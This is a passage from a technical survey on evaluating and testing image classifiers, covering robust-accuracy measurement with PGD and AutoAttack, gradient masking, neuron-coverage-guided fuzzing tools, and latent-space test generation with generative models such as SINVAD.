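Suppose a network classifies 90 of 100 images correctly, and that changes within the budget could fool it on 50 of those. A poorly tuned attack finds 35 of them. The measured robust accuracy is 55%, although the true figure is 40%. Now suppose that a new test generator causes failures from 45 of the same seeds. It appears to beat the gradient attack by ten, but a well-tuned attack might have found all 50. The weak baseline has flattered both the network and the generator. (Whether the two methods had comparable freedom to change the images is a separate problem.)

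*Adversarial robustness does not entail human-aligned categorization* (Reznik, Sipper and colleagues, 2026) shows the size of the effect on real networks. The table compares 100-step PGD with AutoAttack, the ensemble of four attacks mentioned in the previous section, on the same 1,000 ImageNet images with an L∞ budget of 4/255.

| Adversarially trained network | Robust accuracy, 100-step PGD | Robust accuracy, AutoAttack |
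|---|---|---|
| ResNet-101 | 46.5% | 42.2% |
| ViT-B/16 | 52.2% | 49.7% |
| ConvNeXt-L | 61.7% | 60.1% |
| Swin-L | 63.9% | 62.3% |

PGD ranks the four networks in the same order as AutoAttack, but it overstates the robustness of the weakest network the most. Swin-L leads ResNet-101 by 17.4 percentage points under PGD and by 20.1 under AutoAttack.

### Norm and budget

The norm and ε define what the attacker may do, so the tester has to fix them first. Carlini and colleagues argue that without such a definition nobody could refute a claim of robustness. They also require attacks to stay within the defender's stated limits. If a defence is claimed to withstand changes of up to 1.5 in L2, an attack that stays small in L∞ but exceeds 1.5 in L2 does not refute that claim.

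Most researchers use conventional perturbation limits: 8/255 in L∞ or 0.5 in L2 for CIFAR-10, and 4/255 in L∞ for ImageNet. The main reason to use these limits is to allow comparison with published results, and they do not describe any particular attacker.

If ε is too large, the correct label becomes uncertain. Carlini and colleagues note that noise of 0.2 in L∞ makes most CIFAR-10 images unrecognisable. At 0.5, an attacker can turn any image into the same solid grey, so no classifier can do better than guessing. If ε is too small, the attack fails on almost every image, and the test cannot distinguish a robust network from a fragile one.

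A tester can repeat the attack at many budgets and plot robust accuracy against ε to avoid relying on one value. The curve should start at the ordinary accuracy and fall to zero. To save computation, the tester can instead use binary search to find the smallest successful budget for each image, as *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* (2020) does.

### Step size and iterations

ETSI warns that I-FGSM and PGD need careful tuning, especially of the step size α. The allowed range for a pixel is 2ε wide, and a random start can put the pixel at the wrong end, so T steps of size α should cover at least 2ε. Twenty steps of ε/10 cover exactly that distance. *Benchmarking Adversarial Robustness* uses 20 steps of 0.15ε for most white-box tests, which cover 3ε and leave some room for changes of direction.

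The loss is still rising at the last step when the step size α is too small, and it fluctuates or levels off early when α is too large. Croce and Hein tried step sizes of ε/10, ε/4 and 2ε, with and without momentum, on 43 defended networks. Steps of ε/4 with momentum gave the lowest robust accuracy most often. Steps of 2ε, which can move a pixel from one edge of its range to the other, worked best mainly on networks whose gradients were misleading, so finding that very large steps work best is a reason to suspect the gradients.

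The number of iterations has grown since the first attacks. The rule that Kurakin and colleagues chose by judgement in 2016 gives only 10 iterations for a budget of 8/255. Carlini and colleagues report that white-box attacks at this budget generally converge within 100 or 1,000 iterations with a step size of 1/255. They see no reason to stop early, since hardly any real attacker could run 100 iterations but not 1,000.

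They test this setting by doubling the number of iterations. If the attack then succeeds more often, the original number was too low. For one defended CIFAR-10 network, *Improving Adversarial Robustness via Activation Amplification and Attenuation* (2026) lists accuracies of 60.44% under FGSM, 52.70% under 20-step PGD and 51.07% under 100-step PGD, so 20 steps were evidently not quite enough.

Passing the doubling test doesn't prove that the attack is strong. Croce and Hein found that with a fixed step size, the loss usually stops rising after a few iterations, below the level a better-tuned attack reaches. Doubling the iterations then changes nothing, so even a 1,000-step attack can be weak.

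### Restarts and their cost

Testers count an image as broken if PGD succeeds from any of its random starting points. Carlini and colleagues say that at least 10 starting points have proved effective. If robust accuracy keeps falling as the tester adds restarts, the test still uses too few of them.

Restarts multiply the cost. An attack with 20 steps and 10 restarts needs

20 × 10 = 200 gradient passes per input

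or 2 million for the 10,000 test images of CIFAR-10, compared with 10,000 for FGSM. The tester can save some of this by dropping images that the attack has already broken. Suppose the network gets 90% of the images right at the start and the first run reduces this to 50%. The first run then covers 90% of the images and each of the other nine covers at most 50%, so the average is at most 20 × (0.9 + 9 × 0.5) = 108 passes per image.

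A paper that compares two methods should state how many attempts each made per seed. Otherwise a generator that made thousands of attempts may appear to beat a baseline that made one.

### Loss function and target

The usual loss, cross-entropy, can fail on a very confident network. A network first computes a raw score for each class, called a logit, and then converts the logits into confidences. For example, if three classes have logits of 10, 8 and 5 and the first class is correct, the confidence in the correct class is about 88%, and the gradient is usable. Multiplying all the logits by 100 leaves every prediction unchanged, but the confidence becomes so close to 100% that a computer rounds it to 1. The gradient is then exactly zero, and PGD has no direction to follow.

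Croce and Hein found that nearly all the gradient entries of a published CIFAR-10 defence were zero, and PGD had little effect on it. Dividing the logits by a constant, which does not change the network's predicted classes, made the attack much more effective.

One alternative is the CW loss, named after Carlini and Wagner, which subtracts the correct class's logit from the highest wrong one. In the example it is 8 − 10 = −2, and it becomes positive when the network makes a mistake. Its size still depends on the scale of the logits. Croce and Hein therefore proposed the difference of logits ratio, or DLR, which divides by the gap between the highest and third-highest logits:

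DLR = −(z_correct − z_best wrong) / (z_highest − z_third)

This gives −2/5 = −0.4 in the example, and still gives −0.4 after multiplying the logits by 100.

The choice of loss mattered more than the step size in their tests. With the best fixed-step version of PGD, average robust accuracy over the 43 networks was 54.84% with cross-entropy, 50.42% with the CW loss and 50.47% with DLR. An automatically chosen step size lowered these figures by only one or two points, to 54.00%, 49.46% and 48.53%. CW and DLR gave similar averages, but on individual networks CW was up to 21% worse than DLR and never more than 5% better. A bad choice of loss shows up as gradients full of zeros, or as a large drop in robust accuracy after switching to another loss.

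The attacker must also choose between an untargeted attack, which accepts any wrong label, and a targeted one, which aims for a specific wrong label. Targeting each wrong class in turn can work better than one untargeted run, as Gowal and colleagues found on CIFAR-10. A tester who measures robust accuracy should count any wrong label as a model failure, even if the search used targets. If targeted runs cause errors on images where the untargeted attack did not, the untargeted attack was too weak.

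Trying every target class takes a lot of compute. With 20 steps and 10 restarts per target, the nine wrong classes of CIFAR-10 require 1,800 gradient passes per image. ImageNet's 999 wrong classes would require 199,800, so testers usually pick a few likely targets.

Athalye, Carlini and Wagner (2018), in *Obfuscated Gradients Give a False Sense of Security*, used randomly chosen target classes on ImageNet because an untargeted attack can succeed by making the network confuse two similar dog breeds, which reveals little. Targeted attacks are harder to carry out and therefore easier for the network to resist, so their results belong in a separate column from untargeted robust accuracy.

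### Gradient masking

Sometimes no choice of settings helps, because the network's gradients do not lead towards its errors. This is called gradient masking. Adversarial examples still exist within the budget, but an attack that follows the gradient cannot find them.

Athalye and colleagues use the term "obfuscated gradients" for gradient masking that results from how a defence is built. They describe three causes and a remedy for each.

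- Shattered gradients are missing or wrong. Suppose a defence rounds each pixel to one of a few brightness levels before classifying the image. A tiny change to a pixel usually leaves the rounded value as it was, so the gradient is zero. The attacker can run the defence normally in the forward direction, but compute the gradient as if the rounding step had passed the image through unchanged. This works because the rounded image is close to the original.
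- Stochastic gradients vary from run to run because the defence is random, for example because it resizes each image by a random amount. The attacker averages the gradient over many random draws.
- Vanishing or exploding gradients arise when a defence feeds its output back into itself many times, which makes the calculation extremely deep. The attacker rewrites the problem in terms of other variables, so that the gradient does not have to pass through the loop.

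They applied these methods to nine defences accepted at ICLR 2018, a leading machine-learning conference. Seven relied on obfuscated gradients. The new attacks reduced accuracy to 9% or less for six of these and to 55% for the seventh. The other two used adversarial training, including the PGD training of Mądry and colleagues, whose network kept 47% accuracy on CIFAR-10.

Masking has recognisable symptoms, each of which would be impossible if the attacks were working as well as they could.

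1. One-step attacks beat iterative ones. The image that FGSM produces lies inside the budget, so an iterative attack could have reached it too.
2. Black-box attacks beat white-box ones. A white-box attacker has all the same information and more.
3. Random sampling finds errors that the gradient attack misses. Athalye and colleagues suggest trying 100,000 or more random points within the budget.
4. A larger ε does not produce more errors, although it allows every change that a smaller ε does.
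5. Accuracy does not reach zero as ε grows without limit. With no limit, the attacker could replace the image with a picture of something else.

*Systematic Evaluation of Robustness in Fine-tuned Models* (John and Behmanush, 2026) contains some of these symptoms. It reports the lowest accuracy of ordinary networks under each attack, with ε ranging from 0.001 to 0.5. On MNIST, the accuracy of MobileNet, a small network, fell to 10.22% under FGSM, about chance for ten digits, but only to 69.62% under PGD. PGD could have made the same changes as FGSM, so 69.62% cannot be the network's true worst case. For ResNet-50, random noise lowered MNIST accuracy to 7.31%, while FGSM and PGD lowered it only to 36.94% and 31.89%.

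John and Behmanush give no step size, number of steps or number of restarts, so a reader cannot tell whether the networks mask their gradients or the attacks had poor settings. Poor settings seem more likely, since the networks had no defence. They nevertheless conclude that MobileNet performs well on MNIST under almost all the attacks.

The absence of symptoms is weaker evidence than their presence. Carlini and colleagues warn that a useless defence could pass every item on their checklist. They recommend adaptive attacks, which the attacker designs for a specific defence after studying how it works. *On Adaptive Attacks to Adversarial Example Defenses* (2020) describes this process for thirteen defences. The researchers read each paper and its code, guessed where the defence might be weak and, in most cases, wrote a new loss function that gradient descent could follow.

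### AutoAttack

Designing a new attack for every defence takes skill and time, and researchers testing their own defence have little incentive to find the settings that break it. Croce and Hein built AutoAttack so that testers would have nothing to tune. It runs four attacks and counts an image as correctly classified only if all four fail.

| Attack | How it searches | Effort per image |
|---|---|---|
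| APGD with cross-entropy | PGD with automatic step sizes | 1 run of 100 iterations |
| APGD with targeted DLR | The same, aimed at one wrong class at a time | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Targeted FAB | Uses gradients to look for the smallest change that crosses into a wrong class | 9 runs of 100 iterations |
| Square Attack | Changes random square patches, without gradients | 1 run of 5,000 queries |

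Auto-PGD (APGD) starts with a step size of 2ε to explore the whole budget. In a run of 100 iterations, it checks its progress after iterations 22, 41, 57, 70, 80, 87, 93 and 99. If fewer than three-quarters of the steps since the last check raised the loss, it halves the step size and returns to the image with the highest loss so far. It does the same if the last check left the step size unchanged and the highest loss has not improved since. Each step also keeps part of the previous one as momentum.

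The whole set takes up to 1,900 gradient-based iterations and 5,000 forward passes per image, compared with 200 gradient passes for the PGD example above. The extra computation allows for a variety of attacks, which can break different images. If one attack breaks images 1 to 4 out of ten and another breaks images 3 to 6, each alone gives a robust accuracy of 60%, but together they give 40%. Running I-FGSM alongside PGD would add little, since they differ only in the starting point. Square Attack adds more because masked gradients don't affect it.

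Croce and Hein ran AutoAttack on more than 50 networks from 35 papers. In all but two cases, it gave a lower robust accuracy than the original paper had reported, and the drop exceeded 10 percentage points for 13 networks. The research teams had mostly chosen their own attacks and settings, so their figures were not comparable. AutoAttack applies the same procedure to every network, which is why it replaced plain PGD for ranking defences. Croce and Hein describe it as a minimum test for new defences.

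### Robust accuracy in 2026

The public leaderboard RobustBench uses AutoAttack as its standard test. In *VanillaBench*, Bunzel (2026) analysed all 186 robust networks on the leaderboard in July 2026. For each test, the table shows the average and highest robust accuracy, followed by the top network's accuracy on unaltered images.

| Test | Networks | Average robust accuracy | Best robust accuracy | Best network, unaltered images |
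|---|---|---|---|---|
| CIFAR-10, L∞ 8/255 | 98 | 53.44% | 75.28% | 93.6% |
| CIFAR-10, L2 0.5 | 20 | 76.36% | 87.28% | 95.51% |
| CIFAR-100, L∞ 8/255 | 38 | 32.12% | 44.78% | 75.13% |
| ImageNet, L∞ 4/255 | 30 | 46.69% | 62.12% | 78.80% |

CIFAR-100 is a version of CIFAR-10 with 100 classes. All four best scores are from 2024, for networks that use *MeanSparse* (2024), a method that adjusts a network after training. The leaderboard had no network newer than 2024, so these scores are the best on RobustBench but may not be the best overall.

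The CIFAR-10 network that Mądry and colleagues published in 2017 scored 44.04% when Croce and Hein tested it with AutoAttack in 2020, about 31 points below the 2024 record. Even for the best networks, the score still depends on the attack. *MeanSparse* reports 78.21% for its leading CIFAR-10 network under 50-step PGD, almost three points more than under AutoAttack.

Robust accuracy also reflects ordinary mistakes. The best ImageNet network misclassifies 37.9% of images under attack, but it misclassifies 21.2% even without an attack. The attack accounts for the other 16.7 points, slightly less than the 18.3 points it adds to the error of the best CIFAR-10 network. But the attack budget on ImageNet is only half as large, so the smaller increase doesn't mean that the ImageNet network is more robust.

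Robust networks are less accurate on unaltered images. The best ordinary classifiers reach 99.5% on CIFAR-10 and 91.0% on ImageNet, and Bunzel found that the most robust networks trail them by 5.9 and 12.2 points. Part of the gap comes from differences in design, because the best ordinary classifiers are often of another type. When Bunzel compared robust ImageNet networks with ordinary ones of the same design, the average gap was 8.5 points instead of 17.9.

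### How reliable the scores are

*Auto-ART* (Talluri, 2026) reviews two examples from 2025 of errors found in evaluations that had seemed sound. TRADES, a widely used variant of adversarial training, turned out to mask gradients under some training settings. Earlier tests of diffusion purification, in which a generative model cleans an image before it is classified, had computed the gradients through this process incorrectly and drawn too few random samples. When researchers corrected both mistakes, the method's apparent robustness collapsed.

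Talluri also reports that an attack called Margin Decomposition beat AutoAttack on 16 of 20 defended networks. This confirms that AutoAttack's figures are upper bounds too, although we can't tell from the number of wins how much the scores changed.

Similar evidence exists for attacks that can change only a few pixels, but by any amount. *Propose with the Gradient, Accept with the Loss* (2026) compares a new attack with sAA, an ensemble of such attacks, giving each 10,000 iterations. Across all its CIFAR-10 tests, the new attack succeeded in 455 cases that sAA missed, while sAA succeeded in 263 that the new attack missed. On four robust ImageNet networks, the counts were 90 and 60. The new attack is stronger overall, but using either one alone would overstate robustness. These results do not apply directly to the L∞ leaderboards, where attacks have had more years of scrutiny.

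A fixed test is also weak because developers can adapt to it. ETSI cautions testers to check that a system doesn't recognise the test's adversarial examples and treat them specially. RobustBench mentions the risk that new defences will adapt too closely to AutoAttack, and it accepts results from adaptive attacks as a complement. It doesn't require them, because they take a long time and, by definition, can't be standardised. Instead, it restricts which networks it admits, to exclude defences that only hinder gradient attacks.

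Carlini and colleagues consider tests without adaptive attacks to be of very limited use. The two positions conflict less than they seem to, because they concern different networks. For an ordinary or adversarially trained classifier with usable gradients, AutoAttack is a demanding baseline, and later attacks have mostly refined its results. For a network that adds randomness, image cleaning or some other unusual component, a high robustness score under AutoAttack may only mean that the attack failed, which makes AutoAttack a much easier baseline for a test generator to beat.

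## Guiding pixel changes by neuron coverage

The first test generators that software engineers built for neural networks also changed pixels, both to cause wrong answers and to activate as many of the network's neurons as possible. The second goal comes from code coverage, the share of a program's code that a set of tests runs. Tests can't reveal a bug in a line of code they never run.

### Counting active neurons

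A neuron is a small unit of a network that computes a number for each image. Testers call it activated if that number exceeds a threshold t. *DeepXplore* (Pei, Cao and colleagues, 2017) introduced neuron coverage, the share of neurons that at least one test in a suite activates.

Suppose a layer has five neurons, and two images produce these outputs, scaled to run from 0 to 1.

| | Neuron 1 | Neuron 2 | Neuron 3 | Neuron 4 | Neuron 5 |
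|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Image A | 1 | 0.1 | 0.6 | 0 | 0.3 |
| Image B | 1 | 0.7 | 0.2 | 0 | 0.4 |

With t = 0.5, image A activates neurons 1 and 3, for a coverage of 40%. Image B adds neuron 2, which raises coverage to 60%. With t = 0.75, both images activate only neuron 1, so coverage is 20% and image B does not increase it.

The threshold matters just as much in real networks. Harel-Canada, Wang and colleagues (2020), in *Is Neuron Coverage a Meaningful Measure for Testing Deep Neural Networks?*, tested eight networks on unaltered images and found that average coverage was 85.6% at t = 0 and 1.2% at t = 0.75. Sun, Huang and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Test Coverage Criteria for Deep Neural Networks*, note that a few training images can reach 100% coverage, which makes coverage a weak measure of thoroughness.

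Later criteria are finer. One divides the range of outputs that each neuron produced in training into sections and counts how many sections the tests reach. Another, neuron boundary coverage, counts outputs that fall outside that range. According to the survey *Coverage-Guided Testing for Deep Learning Models* (2025), the reasoning is that neuron states that ordinary inputs rarely produce are more likely to accompany errors on unusual inputs.

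### The search loop and three tools

Coverage-guided tools borrow their loop from fuzzing, a way of testing ordinary software with large numbers of altered inputs:

1. Pick a seed from a pool.
2. Change it to produce a mutant.
3. Run the network on the mutant, and record a failure if the answer is wrong.
4. If the mutant raises coverage, add it to the pool.
5. Repeat until the time or the number of attempts runs out.

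Step 4 lets the search keep a mutant that the network classifies correctly and mutate it again later. DeepHunter follows this loop closely. It changes images at random, for example by rotating or brightening them, and can use the finer criteria as well as plain neuron coverage.

DeepXplore uses gradients instead of random changes, and it needs several networks trained for the same task. It starts from an image to which they all give the same label, c. It then picks one network and one inactive neuron, and changes the image by gradient ascent to raise

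(other networks' confidence in c) − λ₁ · (chosen network's confidence in c) + λ₂ · (output of the inactive neuron)

where λ₁ and λ₂ are weights that the tester sets. If the networks end up disagreeing, at least one of them must be wrong, so nobody has to supply a label. This way around the oracle problem is called differential testing. It cannot reveal errors that all the networks share.

DLFuzz needs only one network and compares that network's predictions for the mutant and the seed. Its objective raises the confidence in the most likely wrong classes, lowers the confidence in the original class and raises the outputs of selected neurons. Mutants that stay close to the seed and raise coverage become new seeds.

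Pei and colleagues found that DeepXplore's inputs had 34.4% higher neuron coverage than randomly picked images and 33.2% higher than adversarial examples. This confirms that the search raises coverage, which is part of its objective, but not that coverage helps find faults. DeepXplore and DLFuzz also search directly for inputs that produce wrong answers. Li, Ma and colleagues (2019), in *Structural Coverage Criteria for Neural Networks Could Be Misleading*, argue that this adversarial search is the more likely source of the faults that earlier work credited to high coverage.

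### Adding coverage to an attack

Harel-Canada and colleagues separated the two influences by adding a coverage-raising term to two established attacks, PGD and CW, and varying the term's weight, λ, from 0 to 100,000. CW has no fixed budget and instead weighs the size of the change against a loss. The added term measures how unevenly the neurons in a layer respond to an image, and the attack changes the image to make their outputs more equal.

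The experiments used four small networks on MNIST, two larger ones (ResNet56 and DenseNet121) on CIFAR-10, and two that predict a steering angle from a car's camera images. The smallest network had 478 neurons and the largest 563,210. The experiments generated 2,095 suites of 100 images each. At t = 0.2, the altered suites had on average 17% higher neuron coverage than the original images.

They then asked whether suites with higher coverage revealed more faults, contained more natural images, and led the network to spread its predictions more evenly over the classes. They measured faults by the share of images on which the attack succeeded. They scored naturalness automatically with the Inception Score, which is higher when images are recognisable and varied, and the Fréchet Inception Distance (FID), which is lower when images resemble the originals. They left MNIST out of the naturalness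 test because its digits have no natural scenes to compare.

Each row of the table covers 64 correlations, from different combinations of network, attack and threshold (and, for naturalness, score). Correlations range from −1 to 1, and the researchers called those above 0.7 strong.

| Property | Strong correlation in favour of coverage | Correlation against coverage |
|---|---|---|
| Faults found | 2 of 64 | 33 of 64 |
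| Naturalness | 1 of 64 | 44 of 64 |
| Spread of predictions | 3 of 64 | 21 of 64 |

Most of the correlations with faults were weak, so these figures suggest that coverage is a poor guide to faults more than that it does harm. The clearest sign of harm is that the average attack success rate fell as λ rose, from 65% without the new term to 53% with λ = 1 and 35% with λ = 100,000. This is probably because each step now has to serve two goals, and a change that evens out the neurons' outputs often does little to raise the loss.

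Naturalness also declined in one pair of suites, where coverage rose from 0.29 to 0.33 while FID rose from 0.10 to 2.96, and the second suite looked visibly noisier. However, the study ran PGD with budgets of 0.1, 0.2 and 0.3, at least three times the usual 8/255 for CIFAR-10, so some of the images would have looked unnatural at any level of coverage.

The evidence on the spread of predictions is mixed. Harel-Canada and colleagues conclude that higher coverage biases the predictions, but the average correlation between coverage and spread was slightly positive for both attacks at every threshold. A separate experiment on MNIST supports their conclusion better. They started with 30 correctly classified images of each digit and raised coverage by about 40%. Afterwards, 45% of the network's predictions were "8". Images of an 8 activate more neurons than images of most other digits, so turning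 other digits into 8s is an easy way to raise coverage.

Neuron coverage also doesn't measure which combinations of neurons have been activated. If one neuron detects vehicles and another detects stop signs, a single image with both gives full coverage, although a tester would also want images with each alone and with neither. A network with n neurons has 2ⁿ possible on–off patterns, and full coverage may require only one. The problem is worse in real networks, because many neurons respond to a mixture of unrelated things, such as cats, foxes and cars.

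The researchers also found no strong correlation in favour of coverage in DeepXplore's own test suites, though many of the driving images from DeepXplore and DeepTest, a similar tool, had turned completely white.

### Coverage as a measure of variety

Defenders of coverage can fairly reply that the experiment tested only one, rather forceful, way of raising coverage. The added term makes neurons respond evenly to each image, whereas coverage only requires each neuron to respond to some image in the suite. More importantly, a tester may want coverage to measure a suite's variety rather than predict how many faults it will find, and a better criterion might measure variety well. Harel-Canada and colleagues do not call coverage useless.

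The leading candidate is Neural Coverage (NLC), which Yuan and colleagues proposed in 2023. It has no threshold and measures how much the outputs of a layer's neurons vary, separately and together, across the test suite. In their experiments, it outperformed older criteria. But Kim, Humbatova and colleagues show in *Revisiting "Revisiting Neuron Coverage for DNN Testing"* (2026) that NLC can fall when a tester adds tests. If two tests give a neuron outputs of 10 and −10, the variance is 100. Adding tests with outputs of 5 and −5 lowers it to 62.5, even though the suite still contains the first two tests.

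Yuan and colleagues address this by ignoring any test that would lower the score, but the result then depends on the order of the tests. In Kim and colleagues' experiments, reordering the tests lowered NLC by up to 10.42%. NLC also has no maximum, so a tester cannot use it to decide when to stop. Kim and colleagues still consider it useful for guiding a generator, which only has to check whether a new test raises the score.

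In *Antidote or Placebo?*, Ren, Song and colleagues (2026) tested both claims about coverage, that it indicates faults and that it measures variety, on language models such as BERT, T5 and Llama 2. They made small changes to letters or words in texts that a model handled correctly. Some changes caused an error and others did not. If coverage responds to faults, the error-causing texts should raise it much more than the harmless ones. For models of Llama's type, neuron boundary coverage rose by 0.221 with the error-causing texts and by 0.216 with the harmless ones. Averaged over all criteria and models, the difference was about 0.3 percentage points, so coverage rose mainly because the texts were new.

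Coverage did better as a measure of variety, rising with the spread of the inputs in 26 of 33 settings and with the balance of classes in 30. Using coverage to guide generation produced only slightly more adversarial texts. The paper gives the increase as 4.56% in one place and 3.35% in another. These models process text, so the figures may not hold for image classifiers, but they agree with the earlier results on images.

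### Steering by the loss

A tester looking for failures can use the loss itself as the guide. *Revisiting Neuron Coverage Metrics and Quality of Deep Neural Networks* (Yang, Shi and colleagues, 2022) builds on an earlier study by Yan and colleagues, in which a coverage-driven method was less effective than a gradient-based one. *RobOT* (Wang, Chen and colleagues, 2021) introduces a loss-based score designed to find the tests that most improve a network's robustness when developers add them to its training data.

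High-loss examples are the most useful in adversarial training. But some seeds allow much higher losses than others, so ranking tests by loss alone would favour certain seeds. Wang and colleagues instead estimate how much further the loss could rise within the budget. For an L∞ budget, this first-order loss (FOL) is

FOL = ε · ‖g‖₁ − (p₁g₁ + p₂g₂ + … + pₙgₙ)

where p is the change made so far and g is the gradient of the loss at the changed image. Take the earlier three-pixel gradient, (2, −1, 0.5), with ε = 0.01. At the unaltered seed, FOL is 0.035, exactly the rise that FGSM predicts. After the FGSM step, FOL is 0 if the gradient has stayed the same, because no allowed change promises a further rise.

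A low FOL therefore means the test is near a peak, though possibly a low one. In the two-pixel problem used earlier to explain PGD, the run that got stuck at a loss of 0.2 has an FOL of 0, even though a loss of 1.8 was possible. A very confident network can also produce a misleading 0, because its gradient vanishes.

Wang and colleagues use FOL to choose tests for retraining in two ways. One divides the range of FOL values into equal sections and draws the same number of tests from each. The other takes half the tests from the top of the range and half from the bottom. They compared both with DeepGini, which picks the tests on which the network is least certain. The tests came from FGSM and PGD and from the coverage-guided tools DeepXplore, DLFuzz and the newer ADAPT. Depending on the source, selection by FOL improved robustness 30% to 85% more than DeepGini did.

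They also built a fuzzer that searches for tests with very high or very low FOL, and ran it against ADAPT for 20 minutes on each dataset. Fashion-MNIST contains small pictures of clothing, and SVHN contains small pictures of house numbers. The gain is the increase in robustness after retraining on the tests.

| Dataset | Tests, FOL fuzzer | Tests, ADAPT | Gain, FOL fuzzer | Gain, ADAPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|
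| MNIST | 7,226 | 8,943 | 68.0% | 54.4% |
| Fashion-MNIST | 18,527 | 21,872 | 69.0% | 27.2% |
| SVHN | 24,864 | 33,692 | 40.0% | 34.5% |
| CIFAR-10 | 4,050 | 6,947 | 27.4% | 20.5% |

The FOL fuzzer did best in every comparison and used fewer tests, but most of its average lead comes from Fashion-MNIST. The comparison also favours it, because Wang and colleagues measured robustness with FGSM and 10-step PGD, which are guided by the loss, as the fuzzer is. When they retrained networks on FGSM and PGD examples and evaluated them on the coverage-guided tools' tests, robustness was much lower, with average accuracy between 14% and 19% on CIFAR-10. If those test images still belong to their original classes, coverage-guided tools find faults that training on gradient attacks does not fix.

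### Describing neurons in words

Huang, Sun and colleagues (2024), in *Neuron Semantic-Guided Test Generation for Deep Neural Networks Fuzzing*, try to identify what neurons respond to instead of counting them. Their tool, NSGen, finds the images that activate each neuron most and uses a captioning model to describe what those images have in common, such as "beak" or "black-and-white stripes". For both a seed image and its mutant, NSGen picks the most influential neurons in several layers and puts their descriptions into the sentence "a photo of [predicted class] with [descriptions]". It keeps the mutant if the two sentences differ enough in meaning. When blurring made a network label a bulbul (a songbird) as an indri (a lemur), the descriptions changed from a beak and head to a tail, ears and stripes.

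Huang and colleagues compared NSGen with 12 coverage criteria on three networks and four datasets, using the same image changes for each method. NSGen triggered 21.4% to 61.2% more faults than NLC. On ImageNet with ResNet50, 9,815 of its 9,935 tests triggered faults, compared with 6,651 of 9,980 for NLC and 3,160 of 4,041 for neuron coverage.

These numbers probably overstate the value of the neuron descriptions, because the sentences also contain the predicted class. A mutant that changes the network's prediction changes the sentence too, so NSGen partly selects for failure directly. When Huang and colleagues dropped the sentences and compared only which neurons were influential, NSGen found 6,925 faults on ImageNet and 4,923 on CIFAR-10 with another network, VGG16, while NLC found 6,651 and 5,344. Huang and colleagues did not test the sentences without the class name, which would show how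 much the descriptions contribute.

### Choosing a search objective

For a tester who wants to find failures within a limit on pixel changes, the evidence favours maximising the loss without a coverage term, because the two objectives compete at every step. FOL is a reasonable way to choose tests for retraining, provided that the tester then measures robustness with a stronger attack that was not used in selection or retraining.

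Coverage is easier to justify in tools that change images at random, because the search can use it to decide which correctly classified mutants to keep. But the search can also use a fall in the network's confidence in the correct label, which the tester can read from the outputs without access to the neurons. Running the same tool with coverage guidance turned off, for the same number of mutants, would show whether coverage adds anything. If the goal is variety, the tester can also count the classes and kinds of error among the failures directly, which would show, for example, whether half the digits in a suite had been turned into 8s.

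## Generating tests in the latent space of a generative model

Gradient attacks and coverage-guided tools mostly search among arrangements of pixels, almost all of which look like static. Filling in the 784 pixels of an MNIST image at random, for example, would almost never produce a recognisable 2. Other test generators search a far smaller set of images, those that a generative model can produce. They move through the model's latent space, a compact set of coordinates in which every point corresponds to an image.

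### How coordinates become images

A generative model is a neural network that turns a list of numbers, called a latent vector, into an image. Maryam, Biagiola and colleagues (2024) compare three kinds in *Benchmarking Generative AI Models for Deep Learning Test Input Generation*.

- A variational autoencoder (VAE) has two parts. The encoder compresses an image into a latent vector, and the decoder rebuilds the image from that vector. Training reduces the difference between the original and the rebuilt image. It also adds randomness to the vectors and keeps them spread out like draws from a bell curve. The decoder therefore learns to produce similar images from nearby vectors.
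- A generative adversarial network (GAN) has a generator, which makes images from random vectors, and a discriminator, which classifies images as real or generated. Training improves each against the other until the generated images are hard to tell from real ones. A conditional GAN also takes a class label, so a tester can request a goldfinch. GAN images are often more realistic than those of a VAE, but training is less stable and may leave out some of the variety in the data.
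- A diffusion model learns to remove noise. During training, a program adds noise to images in many small steps, and the network learns to reverse them. To make a new image, the model starts from random noise and cleans it up step by step. Stable Diffusion, a widely used example, follows a text prompt as it does so. A tester can change the image by changing the starting noise.

A toy model shows why moving in these coordinates changes shapes. The model draws one white bar on a black strip of five pixels, and its only latent coordinate sets the bar's position. Position 1 gives (1, 0, 0, 0, 0) and position 5 gives (0, 0, 0, 0, 1). Averaging the pixels of these two images gives (0.5, 0, 0, 0, 0.5), which is two grey bars. Averaging the coordinates gives position 3, which the model draws as (0, 0, 1, 0, 0), a single white bar in the middle.

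Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2024) made the same comparison on real images in *Deceiving Humans and Machines Alike*. With E for the encoder and D for the decoder, they blended images x₀ and x₁ as

x_t = D((1 − t) · E(x₀) + t · E(x₁))

where t runs from 0 to 1. Blending pixels laid one image over the other, while blending latent vectors kept the images in between realistic.

Each latent coordinate of a real model can affect pixels all over the image, and training shapes those effects to match the variation in the training images. But nobody decides in advance what each coordinate represents, so one may change a digit's slant and thickness together, and another may do nothing visible.

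### SINVAD: one coordinate at a time

Kang, Feldt and Yoo (2020) introduced a simple search of this kind in *SINVAD*. It uses a VAE and works as follows:

1. Start from a random latent vector.
2. Add a random number, drawn from a bell curve with standard deviation 1, to one coordinate.
3. Decode the vector into an image, run the classifier on it and compute a score.
4. Keep the change if the score has improved, and undo it otherwise.
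5. Move on to the next coordinate.

The score can be anything the tester wants to optimise. The first experiment used surprise adequacy, which measures how unusual the network's internal activity is compared with its activity on training images, and searched for an image with a chosen level of it. The search reached that level with an image that looked like static when it changed pixels directly, but with one that looked like a digit when it changed the 400 latent coordinates of an MNIST model.

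The 2024 version uses a genetic algorithm to find images that change the classifier's answer. It encodes a seed as a latent vector and makes many copies of that vector with random changes. In each round it keeps the best copies, combines pairs of them by joining the first part of one to the last part of the other, and adds small random changes. A copy that doesn't change the prediction gets an infinitely bad score. The others are scored by their distance from the seed in latent space, and lower is better. To save time, the algorithm also returns randomly chosen coordinates to their original values.

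The resulting images lie very close to the classifier's decision boundary, where its prediction switches from one class to another. On MNIST, the classifier's confidence in its top two classes differed by 0.06 on average, compared with 0.996 for ordinary test images.

### Are the images confusing to people too?

Kang and colleagues tested whether SINVAD changes what an image shows or, like a pixel attack, only the classifier's output. They took 100 seeds each from MNIST and EMNIST, a similar collection of handwritten letters. For each seed, SINVAD produced an image near the boundary between the seed's class and one other class. FGSM and the CW attack then produced images near the same boundary.

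About 300 people per dataset rated how much each image resembled each of the two classes, on a scale from 1 to 5. The confusion score is

5 − |rating for the other class − rating for the seed's class|

A clear 7 rated 5 as a "7" and 1 as a "9" scores 1, while an image rated 3 as both scores 5.

SINVAD's image was the most confusing of the four versions (including the unaltered seed) for 55% of the MNIST seeds and 58% of the EMNIST seeds. The overall difference from FGSM was statistically significant but small to medium in size.

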